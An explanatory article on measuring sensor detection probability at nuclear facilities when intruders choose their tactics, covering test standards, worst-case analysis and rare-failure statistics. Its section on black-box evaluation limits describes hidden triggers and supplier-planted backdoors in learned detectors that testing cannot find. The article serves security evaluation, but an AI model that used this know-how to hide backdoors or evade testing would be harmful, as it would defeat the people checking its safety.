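# Whether detection probability is meaningful against an adversary who chooses inputs

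## What is detection probability, and how is it measured?

Detection probability, the usual measure of how well a security system notices intruders, is the chance that a sensor responds to an intrusion attempt and that somebody then correctly assesses the resulting alarm. Operators of nuclear plants and stores use it to decide whether a fence line or a storage room has enough protection, and regulators use it to set requirements. Engineers estimate it much as they would estimate the failure rate of a valve, by repeating a test many times and counting the results. Unlike wear on a valve, however, an intruder chooses the route, speed, posture and hour, and has a strong incentive to pick the combination that the sensor is most likely to miss. Some newer sensors add to the difficulty because they rely on models fitted to examples, and these models may fail in conditions that nobody has tested.

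The current international guidance on measuring detection probability is *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in July 2025 as No. 49-T of its Nuclear Security Series. The guidance does not bind states, but many base their own rules on the series.

### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system consists of the fences, sensors, cameras, locks, guards, and procedures that protect a site's nuclear material and equipment from an adversary. The IAEA divides the system's work into detection, delay, and response. Detection starts when a sensor picks something up and ends when someone establishes what caused the alarm. Delay is the time the intruder needs to get past barriers. In the response, guards or police must reach the intruder before the theft or sabotage is complete (the IAEA calls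 the chance of this the probability of interruption) and then stop the attempt (the probability of neutralization).

An alarm must also come early enough for guards to interrupt the intruder. If guards need four minutes to arrive and an intruder needs six minutes to get from the outer fence to the target, an alarm at the fence leaves two minutes to spare. An alarm at the last door, with one minute of work left, comes too late, even if that door's sensor never misses. Evaluators therefore combine the detection probabilities and delay times along each credible route to calculate its probability of interruption, and judge the design by the route where that probability is lowest. Each sensor's detection probability is an input to this calculation, so an error in it carries through to the assessment of the whole site.

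### Sensing and assessment

A sensor on its own detects nothing in the full sense of the word. In notes for a course on sensors, Sandia National Laboratories (2015), a US government laboratory that has long tested security equipment, described what a sensor delivers as "only a switch closure in a sensing circuit". Somebody still has to look at a camera picture, or out of a guard post, and decide whether the cause is a person or a rabbit. The IAEA accordingly defines detection probability as a product:

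P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(assessment)

P(sensing) is the chance that an intrusion attempt sets off an alarm. P(assessment) is the chance that staff then judge that alarm correctly. If a sensor responds to 95% of attempts and operators correctly assess 90% of the resulting alarms, the detection probability is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. The same formula appears in older training material, such as Bishop's *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (2008).

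The product is a simplification. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, gives both the product and a looser expression in which detection probability also depends on how long communication and assessment take and how many nuisance alarms the sensor produces. Either factor can lower the detection probability without any change in how the sensor responds to intruders.

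In *Topical Report for DMA*, a presentation on licensing a new Sandia detector, Horowitz (2026) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "detection" for what the US Department of Energy calls "sensing". An NRC requirement of 90% detection therefore applies only to the sensor, while the same requirement from the Department of Energy also covers the operator. Many published test results cover only sensing, even if their columns are labeled "detection".

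### Nuisance alarms and learned detectors

Most alarms at a perimeter have nothing to do with intruders. A nuisance alarm is one with a known, harmless cause, such as an animal, a swaying fence or heavy rain: the sensor has worked properly and responded to something real. A false alarm is one for which nobody can find a cause, and it may point to a fault. (Usage varies a little. The Sandia course notes count false alarms as a kind of nuisance alarm.)

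Excessive nuisance alarms waste time and also make security staff complacent, as Russell and Stern argue in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*. This complacency undermines detection even where the sensor performs well. Sandia National Laboratories used the phrase "cry wolf" for the same effect. In the product above, P(assessment) falls while P(sensing) stays the same. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, describe alarm station operators as often overwhelmed.

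Regulators set targets for both kinds of error. The NRC's guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) recommends that a perimeter system detect, with 90% probability at 95% confidence, a person weighing at least 35 kg who walks, crawls, runs, jumps or rolls across the boundary. By Horowitz's account, it also recommends that sites reduce nuisance and false alarms to one of each per day in each zone, which is about 100 metres of perimeter. In its *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, the NRC judged the guide technically out of date and noted that it does not account for newer technologies that need different testing.

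Turning down a conventional sensor's sensitivity reduces alarms from rain and foliage, but the sensor then detects fewer intruders too. Learned detectors could avoid this tradeoff. A learned detector is a sensor whose alarm decision comes from a model fitted to examples, such as a camera with a neural network that recognises people. *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020) describes one kind used for perimeters. Developers collect sensor data during normal operation, including the effects of weather, and fit a model to the normal pattern. The installed system raises an alarm when new data depart from that pattern. If the model can distinguish a storm from a person, the site can keep its sensitivity and avoid most nuisance alarms.

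Sandia's Deliberate Motion Analytics, the detector in Horowitz's presentation, is a partly learned system of this sort. It combines the output of several sensors, such as radar and video, and looks for the purposeful movement that distinguishes a person from a bush in the wind. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) listed machine learning among its methods and reported that, on a day with a rainstorm, radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms at a traditional perimeter while the fused algorithm produced no nuisance alarms. Such a reduction would appeal to a control room, but this is a single day reported by the developer, and a count of nuisance alarms doesn't show whether the algorithm would have detected an intruder in that rain.

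Russell (2026) writes in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* that physical security is one of a nuclear plant's major operating costs. He estimates that, for a simulated small reactor, a perimeter designed around the algorithm would cost 40% less than a traditional one. Much of the simplification comes from omitting features such as cable trenches and fence lighting.

### From trials to a figure

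A performance test is a series of trials under a plan that sets the goal, place, scenario, procedure and passing criterion before the first trial. The IAEA wants such tests to be repeatable, so that different experts who follow the same plan get comparable results.

Testers cannot measure a probability exactly with a finite number of trials, so the plan pairs the target with a confidence level. In "95% at 95% confidence", the first figure is a claim about the sensor and the second describes the test. The IAEA loosely explains confidence as the likelihood that the derived metric is accurate. More exactly, the confidence level is how often the test procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole procedure many times.

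In the simplest procedure, testers run a set number of trials, and the sensor fails if it misses even once. The IAEA tabulates how many trials this takes for various target detection probabilities and confidence levels. Its table lists 59 trials for a detection probability of 95% at 95% confidence.

Let p be the true probability that the sensor responds on any one trial, and suppose that the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The chance of a response on all n trials is then pⁿ. Now take a sensor that responds only 95% of the time, right at the edge of the claim. Its chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss is

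0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

which is just under 5%. Any worse sensor has a smaller chance still. So a tester who certifies "at least 95%" only after 59 responses in 59 trials will wrongly certify a substandard sensor less than one time in twenty, and that is what 95% confidence means here. With 58 trials the chance would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.051, slightly too high. Hence 59.

The resulting 95% is a lower bound, and the sensor may be much better. Sandia National Laboratories explains in the course notes that such a figure mainly means there has not been enough testing to prove a higher one. Russell's results for Deliberate Motion Analytics beyond the fence line are an example. Testers walked, ran, and crawled across the area, both on hands and knees and on their bellies, and the system missed none of them. The reported probability of sensing is still 92% at 95% confidence for each way of crossing, because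 there were too few trials to support a higher figure.

The rule would also reject nearly half of sensors that respond 99% of the time, because each has a chance of only 0.99⁵⁹, or about 0.55, of passing the 59-trial test. The IAEA calls the method practical where the true detection probability is close to 100%. Other procedures allow some misses in exchange for more trials, but however many trials are run, the measured rate must exceed the target by some margin to show with 95% confidence that the true rate meets it. One passage of the IAEA guidance, on a target of 85% at 95% confidence, can be read as wrongly saying that a measured rate of exactly 85% is enough if there are many trials.

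The derivation assumes that p is the same on every trial, or at least that it is the average over a fixed mix from which the testers draw at random. It does not establish whether a real intruder will draw from the same mix.

### The metal sphere

An annex to the IAEA guidance gives a complete example plan for a microwave sensor at an outdoor perimeter. The sensor has a transmitter at one end of a zone and a receiver at the other, and it raises an alarm when something disturbs the beam between them. The plan uses a hollow aluminium sphere, 30 cm across, in place of a crawling person. The sphere is meant to be a demanding target, on the assumption that a sensor that responds to it will also respond to easier ones.

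Two testers stand on opposite sides of the beam, each holding a cord tied to the sphere. They draw it across at 0.3 metres per second, first from the outside in and then from the inside out, and record whether each pass triggers an alarm. They repeat this until they have enough trials for the stated goal of at least 88% detection probability at 85% confidence. A guard watches the zone during the test because the perimeter is only partly protected.

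The plan calls its result a probability of detection, but the worksheet records only alarms, and nobody grades the operator who receives them. By the IAEA's own definition, the test measures sensing. A separate example plan tests the cameras used for assessment. Helpers hold up triangles, circles and squares at the far end of the zone, and staff in the alarm station try to name the shapes on the monitor. That test is pass or fail, so it gives no P(assessment) to multiply by the sensing probability. A site that ran both plans would know whether its sensor and cameras worked, but would still lack a measured detection probability in the full sense. The guidance also describes tests that follow an alarm through to the operator's judgement, which come closer to measuring it.

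The sphere test is also narrow by design, covering only one target at one speed in daylight. How widely its result applies depends on whom the site is supposed to keep out.

### The threat, the average and the worst case

A design basis threat is a state's official description of the adversaries that a site must withstand, including their motives, capabilities and range of tactics. The IAEA wants performance tests to include all these tactics, by day and by night and in different environmental conditions. It recommends a library of defeat methods to help evaluators test the tactics realistically.

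Average-case detection probability is detection probability averaged over a stated test distribution, which is the mix of tactics and conditions from which testers draw their trials. For example, a system might always detect one tactic and detect another half the time. If nine in ten trials use the first tactic and the rest use the second, the average is 0.95.

Worst-case detection probability is the lowest detection probability over a stated set of tactics. For the same system, it is 0.5. An intruder who picked a tactic at random, as the testers did, would have a 0.95 probability of being detected. One who knew the system would pick the tactic least likely to be detected, which lowers the probability to 0.5.

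## Does detection probability belong to the sensor or to the sensor and its adversary together?

A security system that always detects one tactic and detects another half the time has no single detection probability until someone specifies which tactic the intruder will use. Instructors at Sandia similarly warn in their course on sensors that salespeople often quote a detection probability of 0.97 for a product, when the true value depends on the situation and in particular on what the adversary can do. Designers therefore can't determine the probability before they define the threat. The instructors call a figure useless unless it comes with a good description of the test criteria. They advise setting the sensor up in surroundings like the site's and testing it with people who have the skills and equipment expected of the adversary.

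Bishop writes in his slides for Sandia that detection probability depends on the target's size and speed, the sensor hardware, the installation, the sensitivity setting, the weather, the state of maintenance, and the method of intrusion, such as walking, jumping or tunnelling. Hardware, installation, sensitivity and maintenance describe the sensor at the time. Size, speed and method describe the intruder, and the weather describes neither.

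### Detection probability as a function

Let D(s, t, c) be the chance that a sensor with setting s detects an attempt made with tactic t under conditions c. "Setting" here covers everything on the sensor's side, including its installation and state of repair.

A single number can come out of this function in several ways. Testers can hold the tactic and the conditions fixed, as they do when they pull a metal sphere through a microwave beam in daylight, and report D at that one point. They can also draw their trials from a test distribution, which gives each combination of tactic and conditions a weight w(t, c), with the weights adding up to 1. Their trials then estimate an average:

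average case = Σ w(t, c) × D(s, t, c)

Or they can look for the lowest value over a stated set of tactics T, under given conditions:

worst case = min D(s, t, c), for t in T

All of these summaries of D lose information. The average also depends on how the testers weighted the tactics, but in a real attack the adversary sets those weights.

The official threat description does not supply those weights. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, sums up the threat on the ground as walkers, runners, crawlers, jumpers and rollers, with no frequencies attached. An evaluator can take a minimum over this list, but has to add weights to compute an average. Each category is also broad. "Walker" covers every speed, direction and build, so a figure for walkers already summarizes many values of D.

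*Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), a report by Sandia and NRC staff, treats the weather at the time of an attack as aleatory uncertainty, meaning inherent randomness. This seems to let testers safely average over the weather, and it suits an adversary who has to act on a fixed date. But an adversary who can wait chooses when to attack, and so has some choice of weather.

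Byrum and colleagues state that detection figures depend on the adversary's methods. Their example is an entry point that someone might try to pass by force, stealth or deceit, each with its own detection probability. They add that figures for assessment, which is the operator's part of the job, also depend on the tactic.

Multiplying the probability of sensing by the probability of correct assessment gives the right detection probability for each tactic, but multiplying averages from separate tests can give the wrong average. Suppose testers use two tactics equally often. The sensor responds to every attempt with the first tactic and 20% of attempts with the second, while operators correctly assess 20% of alarms from the first and all alarms from the second. The detection probability is 20% for both tactics, but sensing and assessment each average 60%, and multiplying those averages gives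 36%.

### An example with three tactics

Suppose a sensor detects tactic A 99% of the time, tactic B 97% of the time and tactic C 40% of the time, all under the same conditions. In the test, A makes up 60% of the trials, B 38% and C 2%. The average is

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.38 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.9706

or about 97%, the salesperson's figure. An adversary who knows about C faces 40%. Out of a hundred intruders the reported figure leads a site to expect about three misses, and against a hundred who know the weak tactic the sensor would miss about sixty.

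The average is also very insensitive to C. If the sensor missed C every single time, the average would fall only to 96.3%.

Changing the mix, on the other hand, moves the figure a long way without anyone touching the sensor:

| Trials in the test | Figure for the same sensor |
|---|---|
| A and B only, in the original proportions | 98% |
| 60% A, 38% B, 2% C | 97% |
| One third each | 79% |
| C only | 40% |

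The 40% is the lowest detection probability that an adversary limited to these three tactics can face, however much that adversary knows. It is not a forecast, since someone who wrongly believes that B is the weak tactic faces 97%, and someone who picks blindly among the three faces 79%. A fourth tactic could have a detection probability below 40%. An adversary could plausibly know a good deal, since the IAEA tells evaluators to consider insiders who work together with outsiders.

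### The case for a sensor property

A buyer choosing between two microwave sensors still needs figures from the same test, a regulator needs a pass mark, and a maintenance crew needs to know whether a sensor has drifted since last year. If everyone agrees on a reference tactic t₀ and reference conditions c₀, then D(s, t₀, c₀) varies only with s. In that sense it is a property of the sensor, much as fuel consumption on a standard driving cycle is a property of a car. The IAEA lists repeatable results, clear pass criteria and low cost among the benefits of testing one element at a time, but notes that such tests yield limited data.

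According to the IAEA, a sensor with a detection probability of 90% has a 90% chance of detecting an intrusion attempt. That is true of attempts like the ones in the trials, but not necessarily of an attempt designed with the sensor in mind.

Comparing sensors by their average detection rates can mislead for the same reason. If a second sensor detects each of A, B and C 90% of the time, it does worse than the first on the original mix of trials (90% against 97%) but better against an adversary who knows both sensors (90% against 40%). A buyer who sees only the averages would choose the first sensor, and whether that is a mistake depends on which intruders it will face.

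### When physics orders the tactics

For some sensors a fixed test supports a much broader claim, because engineers know beforehand which tactics are harder to detect. Radar is the standard case. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up what comes back, and an object's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects, expressed as an area. For a metal sphere much larger than the wavelength, the cross-section is simply the area of its outline. A sphere 30 cm across has

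π × 0.15² ≈ 0.07 square metres

and this stays the same however the sphere turns, which makes it a convenient test target.

Russell compares the sphere's radar cross-section with estimates for people, which are about 0.3 square metres for a person crawling on hands and knees and about 0.1 for a person crawling on the belly. The sphere reflects less than either, so a radar that responds to it should also respond to the crawlers.

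The argument has two premises. One is that detection depends on the tactic only through the radar cross-section, and the other is that it never becomes less likely as the cross-section grows. Given both,

D(s, t, c) ≥ D(s, sphere, c)

for every tactic t with a cross-section of at least 0.07 square metres. So a lower bound from sphere trials is also a lower bound on the worst case over that whole class of tactics. The testers never had to guess what an adversary would choose, because they tried something harder than anything in the class. Where such an ordering holds, it largely answers the objection to fixed trials.

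Russell argues that a jumping or rolling intruder reflects more than the sphere, so testers can shorten the baseline test by dragging the sphere instead of jumping and rolling. At each of eleven points spaced 10 metres apart, a tester will walk across at about 0.9 metres per second and run across as fast as is safe, and testers will drag the sphere across. This only checks that the equipment works before the vulnerability tests start. Russell would want 30 or more trials for a proper performance test.

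Part of the reasoning infers performance on hard cases from performance on easy ones. The NRC's target is an intruder weighing as little as 35 kg, and Russell notes that such people are hard to find, so the testers who walk and run will be larger. A larger person is normally easier for a radar to detect, so detecting these testers is weak evidence that the radar would detect a 35 kg intruder. The sphere trials may fill this gap if the difference in speed does not matter. But then the evidence about small intruders comes from the sphere, not the testers, and the ordering by cross-section doesn't show whether speed matters.

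The IAEA applies similar logic to whole sites. It suggests that evaluators selecting attack scenarios for a full test consider a worst case, or "bounding" scenarios hard enough to show how the system would perform in less demanding ones. This too works only if someone can tell which scenarios are less demanding.

### Does a learned detector have such an ordering?

The system in Russell's plan combines radar with lidar, which measures distances using laser light, and with thermal cameras whose pictures go through video analytics. The comparison of 0.07 with 0.1 square metres applies only to the radar. An aluminium ball and a crawling person differ in far more than size on a thermal camera, and software fitted to pictures of people could treat the ball quite differently. The ball may well be the harder target for the cameras too, but radar cross-sections cannot establish that. The combined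 system's outcome also depends on how the algorithm weighs one sensor against another.

A simple radar alarm compares the strength of the echo with a threshold, so making an echo stronger cannot stop it from raising an alarm. A camera with a neural network also uses a threshold, but it compares it with a score computed from many thousands of pixel values. The score ranks all possible inputs from least to most likely to raise an alarm, and in this trivial sense every detector has an ordering. A test sphere is useful because engineers know its place in the order before the trial, from its size, which they can measure with a ruler. With a neural network, they generally have to run the network on an input to find its place.

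Ordinary training also doesn't give testers a reliable ordering of which people are easier to detect. Developers adjust the model until it makes few errors on its training examples, and nothing in that procedure requires the score to rise with a person's size or fall as the person gets closer to the ground. As a rough trend, a large, close, well-lit figure will probably be easier to recognise than a small, distant one, but the trend allows exceptions, and an adversary needs only one.

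The perimeter detectors that Eggers and Sample described raise an alarm when the data depart from a learned pattern of normal operation. This gives the data a natural ordering, since an alarm is more likely the further they are from normal. However, the learned model defines that distance, so an engineer who knows an intruder's height and speed still can't say how far from normal the resulting data will be.

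Evaluators can test a proposed ordering on a particular detector. If a developer claims that crawling is harder to detect than walking at any speed and in any light, testers can run both tactics over a range of speeds and lighting and compare the detection rates. One clear reversal refutes the claim. If crawling is harder to detect in every test, the results support the claim, but only for the combinations tested and others that there is good reason to think are similar. A designer could also build an ordering into the detector, for example by forcing its score to rise with the target's measured size. The evaluator would then have to check the software that measures size.

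If nobody knows how to rank the tactics by difficulty, success against a hard one no longer shows that the sensor will detect the easier ones. A sensor that detects crawlers and walkers could formally have any detection probability from 0 to 100% against a tactic that looks intermediate. A worst-case figure then covers only the tactics that testers used, and each tactic needs its own trials. Showing 95% detection at 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a miss. Testing ten tactics in four kinds of weather would therefore take 2,360 trials for one sensor setting, and the result would apply only to those forty combinations.

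### Path analysis

When evaluators assess whole sites rather than single sensors, they use path analysis to account for at least the adversary's choice of route. The IAEA defines a path as a time-ordered series of adversary actions and the places where they happen.

Matter (2007) explains the procedure in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter for a Sandia training course. The analyst draws the facility as nested areas around the target, with a layer of protection between each area and the next, and assigns a detection probability and a delay time to every fence, wall or door in a layer. The critical detection point on each path is the last sensor where an alarm still gives the guards time to arrive before the intruder finishes. The probability of interruption is the chance that the intruder has triggered a correctly assessed alarm by that point.

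Take again the site where guards need four minutes to arrive and an intruder has six minutes of work left at the outer fence and one at the last door. Add a building door where four and a half minutes remain, and it becomes the critical detection point. If the detection probabilities are 0.90 at the fence and 0.80 at the building door, and a miss at one makes a miss at the other no more likely, the probability of interruption is

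1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 0.98

The analyst, or more often a computer program, repeats this for every path and ranks the results. The IAEA uses the most vulnerable path to judge interruption, while Matter uses it to rate the whole system, including the guards' chance of winning the encounter, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The rating does not depend on how often intruders take that path.

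Some programs go further. Byrum and colleagues say that pathway tools should let the user mark the point where the adversary switches from avoiding detection to saving time. The modelled intruder therefore plans a route with some care, but usually still faces a fixed detection probability at each sensor.

The IAEA recommends that evaluators keep performance test results in a data library and take the detection probabilities for their models from it. In its example plan for indoor motion sensors, a tester walks and then crawls from the door of a storage room to the rack of nuclear material, at 0.3 metres per second, along each of three routes chosen in advance. The room passes only if at least two sensors respond before the tester reaches the rack in every walking and crawling test. This rule usefully prevents good results for walking from making up for bad ones for crawling. But three crawls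 are very few. A room with only an even chance of passing each crawl would pass all three one time in eight.

The software in Matter's course offers the analyst only three broad classes of tactic, force, stealth and deceit, and the choice determines which detection and delay values go into the calculation. Matter insists that the analyst replace the program's representative values with site-specific ones. That corrects for the site's soil, weather and installation, but all stealthy tactics still share a single entry.

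Byrum and colleagues treat delay with more care than detection. They write that the time needed to get through a barrier depends on the adversary's method and is not inherent in the task, and they want analysts to know at least the minimum and median times. In their example tables, which use invented data, each delay time is listed with the method of defeat. The sensing table has no column for method. It gives a microwave sensor a single value, 0.70, although they say that detection also depends on tactics. They advise that inputs should reflect actual performance and not an upper or lower threshold. This is more sensible than entering the regulator's requirement and hoping the sensor meets it, but it leaves open which tactic the "actual performance" refers to.

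Path analysis as commonly practised therefore uses the worst case across routes but the average case, or close to it, within each sensor. This combination can identify the wrong route as the most vulnerable. If the sensor from the three-tactic example covers the north side of a site, and the sensor that detects every tactic 90% of the time covers the south, with everything else equal, the analysis uses 97% for the north and 90% for the south. The site's managers would then spend the money for improvements on the south, although an adversary who knows about tactic C would enter from the north, where the chance of detection is 40%.

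Adding sensors in series does not remove the problem. Suppose the north side has two of the same sensor, one behind the other, and the intruder uses the same tactic against both. From the average figures, the analyst calculates a detection probability of 1 − 0.03², or 99.9%. With tactic C it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Even for an intruder who draws tactics from the testers' own mix, the correct value is 99.2%, so the analyst's figure understates the chance of a miss by a factor of about eight. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but an intruder who gets past the first sensor is quite likely to be using C, which makes a second miss more likely. Analysts often lower their inputs by a few percentage points to be conservative, which helps with small errors but does not cover a drop from 97% to 40%.

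One remedy, which needs only simple arithmetic, is to calculate the probability of interruption separately for every tactic on every path and take the lowest result. Programs that already store separate values for force, stealth and deceit could store more. But the data are missing, and collecting them would require measuring each sensor against each tactic.

Scenario analysis, which the IAEA describes alongside path analysis, fills part of the gap. Experts look for elements of the system that an adversary might defeat and build detailed attacks around them. They can include tactic C in a scenario whatever the average in the data library, but only if someone on the team knows about it.

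## Can random trials reach the inputs an adversary would choose?

Random trials, unlike scenario analysis, might seem able to reveal a weak tactic that nobody on the team suspects, since testers who draw their tactics by lot can stumble on it. Their chance of doing so depends on the weight that the test distribution gives to the tactic. The weight may be small, or so small that no feasible test would include the tactic, or zero. (In this section a miss is an attempt that raises no alarm, so the figures describe sensing alone.)

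### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a tactic makes up 2% of the test distribution. The chance that it never comes up in 59 trials is

0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30

so a sensor that always misses this tactic and always detects everything else would pass a 59-trial test three times in ten. When the tactic does come up, it usually does so only once or twice, which is too few trials to estimate how often the sensor detects it. Testers who know about the tactic can give it trials of its own, so they need luck only for weaknesses they haven't thought of.

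More generally, let ε be the frequency of misses under the test distribution. For a single weak tactic, this is the tactic's weight times the chance of a miss when someone uses it. The chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, this has to be no more than 0.05, so testers need

n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε when ε is small. For a frequency of 5%, the approximation gives 60 trials and the exact formula gives 59.

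| Frequency of misses | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at two minutes per trial, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | over 11 years |

These counts are for seeing a single miss, and estimating how often misses occur takes many more trials. For N random trials, the relative variance of the estimate is (1 − ε)/(εN), a standard result given in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026). A standard error of 10% of the true value therefore requires about 100/ε trials. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is about 380 years of walk tests.

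If testers choose at random among ten options for each of six features of an attempt, such as its route, speed and posture, each of the million possible combinations has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in any trial. A weakness usually covers many combinations, though. If it depends on only two of the six features, with one bad option for each, it comes up in 1% of trials, and 300 trials would probably reveal it. Random trials are therefore much better at finding broad weaknesses than narrow ones. This is acceptable in ordinary reliability engineering, where a failure that chance produces once in a million attempts will hardly ever happen, but an intruder who knows which combination defeats the detector can use it every time.

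If the test distribution gives a tactic zero probability, the results will be the same whether the sensor always detects that tactic or never does, no matter how many trials testers run. Testers can leave a tactic out because nobody thought of it, because it would be dangerous to try, or for practical reasons such as the shortage of 35 kg testers in Russell's plan.

### Formal limits on black-box testing

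Srivastava (2026) turns some of these observations into theorems in a single-author preprint, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. The tester sees only a model's outputs and wants to estimate its expected loss in actual use. The model may behave unsafely on inputs that meet a hidden condition, called a trigger, and be indistinguishable from a safe model on all others. The trigger occurs with frequency at most ε in the test and at least δ in use. Srivastava's examples don't need an adversary. In one, a self-driving car rarely encounters snow in testing and is then bought by someone who lives in a snowy region.

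For a fence sensor, the trigger would be a tactic that the sensor misses. ε would be the tactic's weight in the trials, and δ would be the share of real intruders who use it. If every intruder knows about the weakness, δ may be close to 1.

The first theorem concerns a passive tester, who runs m trials drawn at random from the test distribution. For any way of turning the results into an estimate, the expected error for the worse of two models, one safe and one unsafe, is at least

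(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest. The proof compares the two models. Unless a trial hits a trigger they produce the same results, and with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ no trial does. The tester then has no basis for telling them apart, and any estimate will be well off for at least one of them.

For example, suppose a sensor always misses one trigger and nothing else, the trigger appears in one in a thousand random trials, and intruders always use it. With 59 trials, the bound is 0.25 × 0.94, or about 24 percentage points. This is conservative. When no trial hits the trigger, the true miss rate could be 0% or 100%, so an estimate of x% is off by x points in one case and 100 − x in the other. These errors always average 50 points, which raises the bound to 0.94 × 50, or about 47 points.

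The second theorem allows the tester to choose each trial based on earlier results. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the inputs with a hash function, a formula whose values look random, so that each new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger whatever the tester has learned so far. In m trials the chance of hitting one is then at most mε. But the resulting lower bound on the error, (εL/4) × (1 − mε), is only about 0.02 percentage points with the same figures. An intruder who doesn't know where the triggers are will hit them, on average, no more often than the tester does, and needs information the tester lacks to do better.

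In the third theorem, the intruder has a secret key that the tester lacks. The key belongs to a trapdoor function, which is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. With the key, the intruder can calculate a matching second part for any first part. Without it, the tester has only a negligible chance of finding a trigger with any feasible amount of computing. This holds only if trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers assume but have not proved, and if the tester can't run the function forwards. A tester who could run it forwards could make a trigger by picking a second part and calculating the first.

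The passive theorem fits a camera at a fence quite well, since it mainly requires a tactic that is rare in trials and common in attacks, and an adversary can bring that about. The trapdoor theorem would apply if someone had built a secret trigger into the detector's software, for instance at the supplier. It does not describe a detector that merely has weaknesses left over from training.

The least realistic assumption is that the sensor's outputs on other inputs give no hint of the trigger. A camera's neural network usually computes a confidence score, and similar images tend to get similar scores, so testers may notice the score dropping before the detector misses anyone. The scattered triggers of the second theorem give no such warning. Intruders at a fence also have less freedom than Srivastava assumes, because they can't choose pixels directly and can only change the image through what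 they physically do. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden conditions of this kind.

Another theorem covers testers who can inspect the model's internals, so they don't have to wait for a trigger. But it requires samples from actual use, and a nuclear site has very few real intrusions to sample. The proof also needs tidying, because partway through Srivastava finds that an earlier sample size is too small and replaces it.

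### Importance sampling

If the score does give some warning of failure, testers can use one of several statistical methods that estimate the probability of rare events from far fewer trials than they would need if they waited for misses to occur by chance. Most of these methods still need thousands of trials or more, so they suit tests of software better than tests with people at a fence. With a learned detector, testers can run recorded or simulated images through the model, but the estimate then also depends on how realistic the images are.

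The methods start from a probability distribution over inputs. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) estimates the probability that random inputs fall inside the failure region. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) assumes a known input density and describes a failure as rare under that density.

In importance sampling, testers draw more inputs from the region where they expect failures. To correct for this, they weight each failure by p/q, where p is the input's probability under the original distribution and q is its probability under the distribution they used.

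Suppose that one image in a thousand shows a person in unusual lighting, that the detector misses half of these, and that it never misses anyone else. The frequency of misses is 0.0005. A thousand random images would most likely contain one unusual image or none, and so one miss at most. If the testers instead take half their images from the unusual group, they will get about 500 unusual images and 250 misses. Each unusual image was 500 times as likely to come up as it would have been originally, so each miss counts for 1/500, or 0.002. The estimate is

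250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005

as it should be. Its standard error is about 5% of the true value, a precision that plain sampling would need some 670,000 images to match.

The detector missed half the people in unusual lighting, and this is the rate that matters if an intruder can choose the lighting. The correction scales those 250 misses down to one in two thousand because the method is designed to recover the average.

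The method needs q to be above zero wherever a failure is possible under p. To work well, it also needs q to give enough weight to every important group of failures, and testers usually don't know in advance where these are. Adaptive versions update q during testing. For language models with very low error rates, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method, in which testers draw inputs, see which ones fail, and shift the sampling towards these before drawing again.

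Adaptive sampling can miss some failures when they have several separate causes. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three failure regions, where an existing adaptive method failed to find the third and gave a biased estimate. Testers may not notice such an error, because the regions already found can produce a stable and plausible estimate.

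A common precaution is to keep drawing a share of the inputs from the original distribution, as both *Five-Nines* and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) do. If that share is 10%, q is at least a tenth of p everywhere, so no failure can have a weight above ten, which prevents a single unexpected failure from dominating the estimate. The precaution does little to help testers find a narrow region they have overlooked, because only the 10% of trials drawn from the original distribution are sure to have any chance of reaching it.

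### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. Kahn and Harris introduced it in 1951 to estimate particle transmission, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method requires a score that rises as the network gets closer to failure and reaches zero when it fails. For a camera, the score could be the alarm threshold minus the detector's confidence that a person is present.

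The procedure, with the settings that Webb and colleagues used in their main experiment, runs as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and take the lowest score among them as the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
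5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If the level reaches zero after exactly six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The fourth step can require ten million runs of the network per round. A computer can do that quickly for a small network, but that many walk tests would be infeasible.

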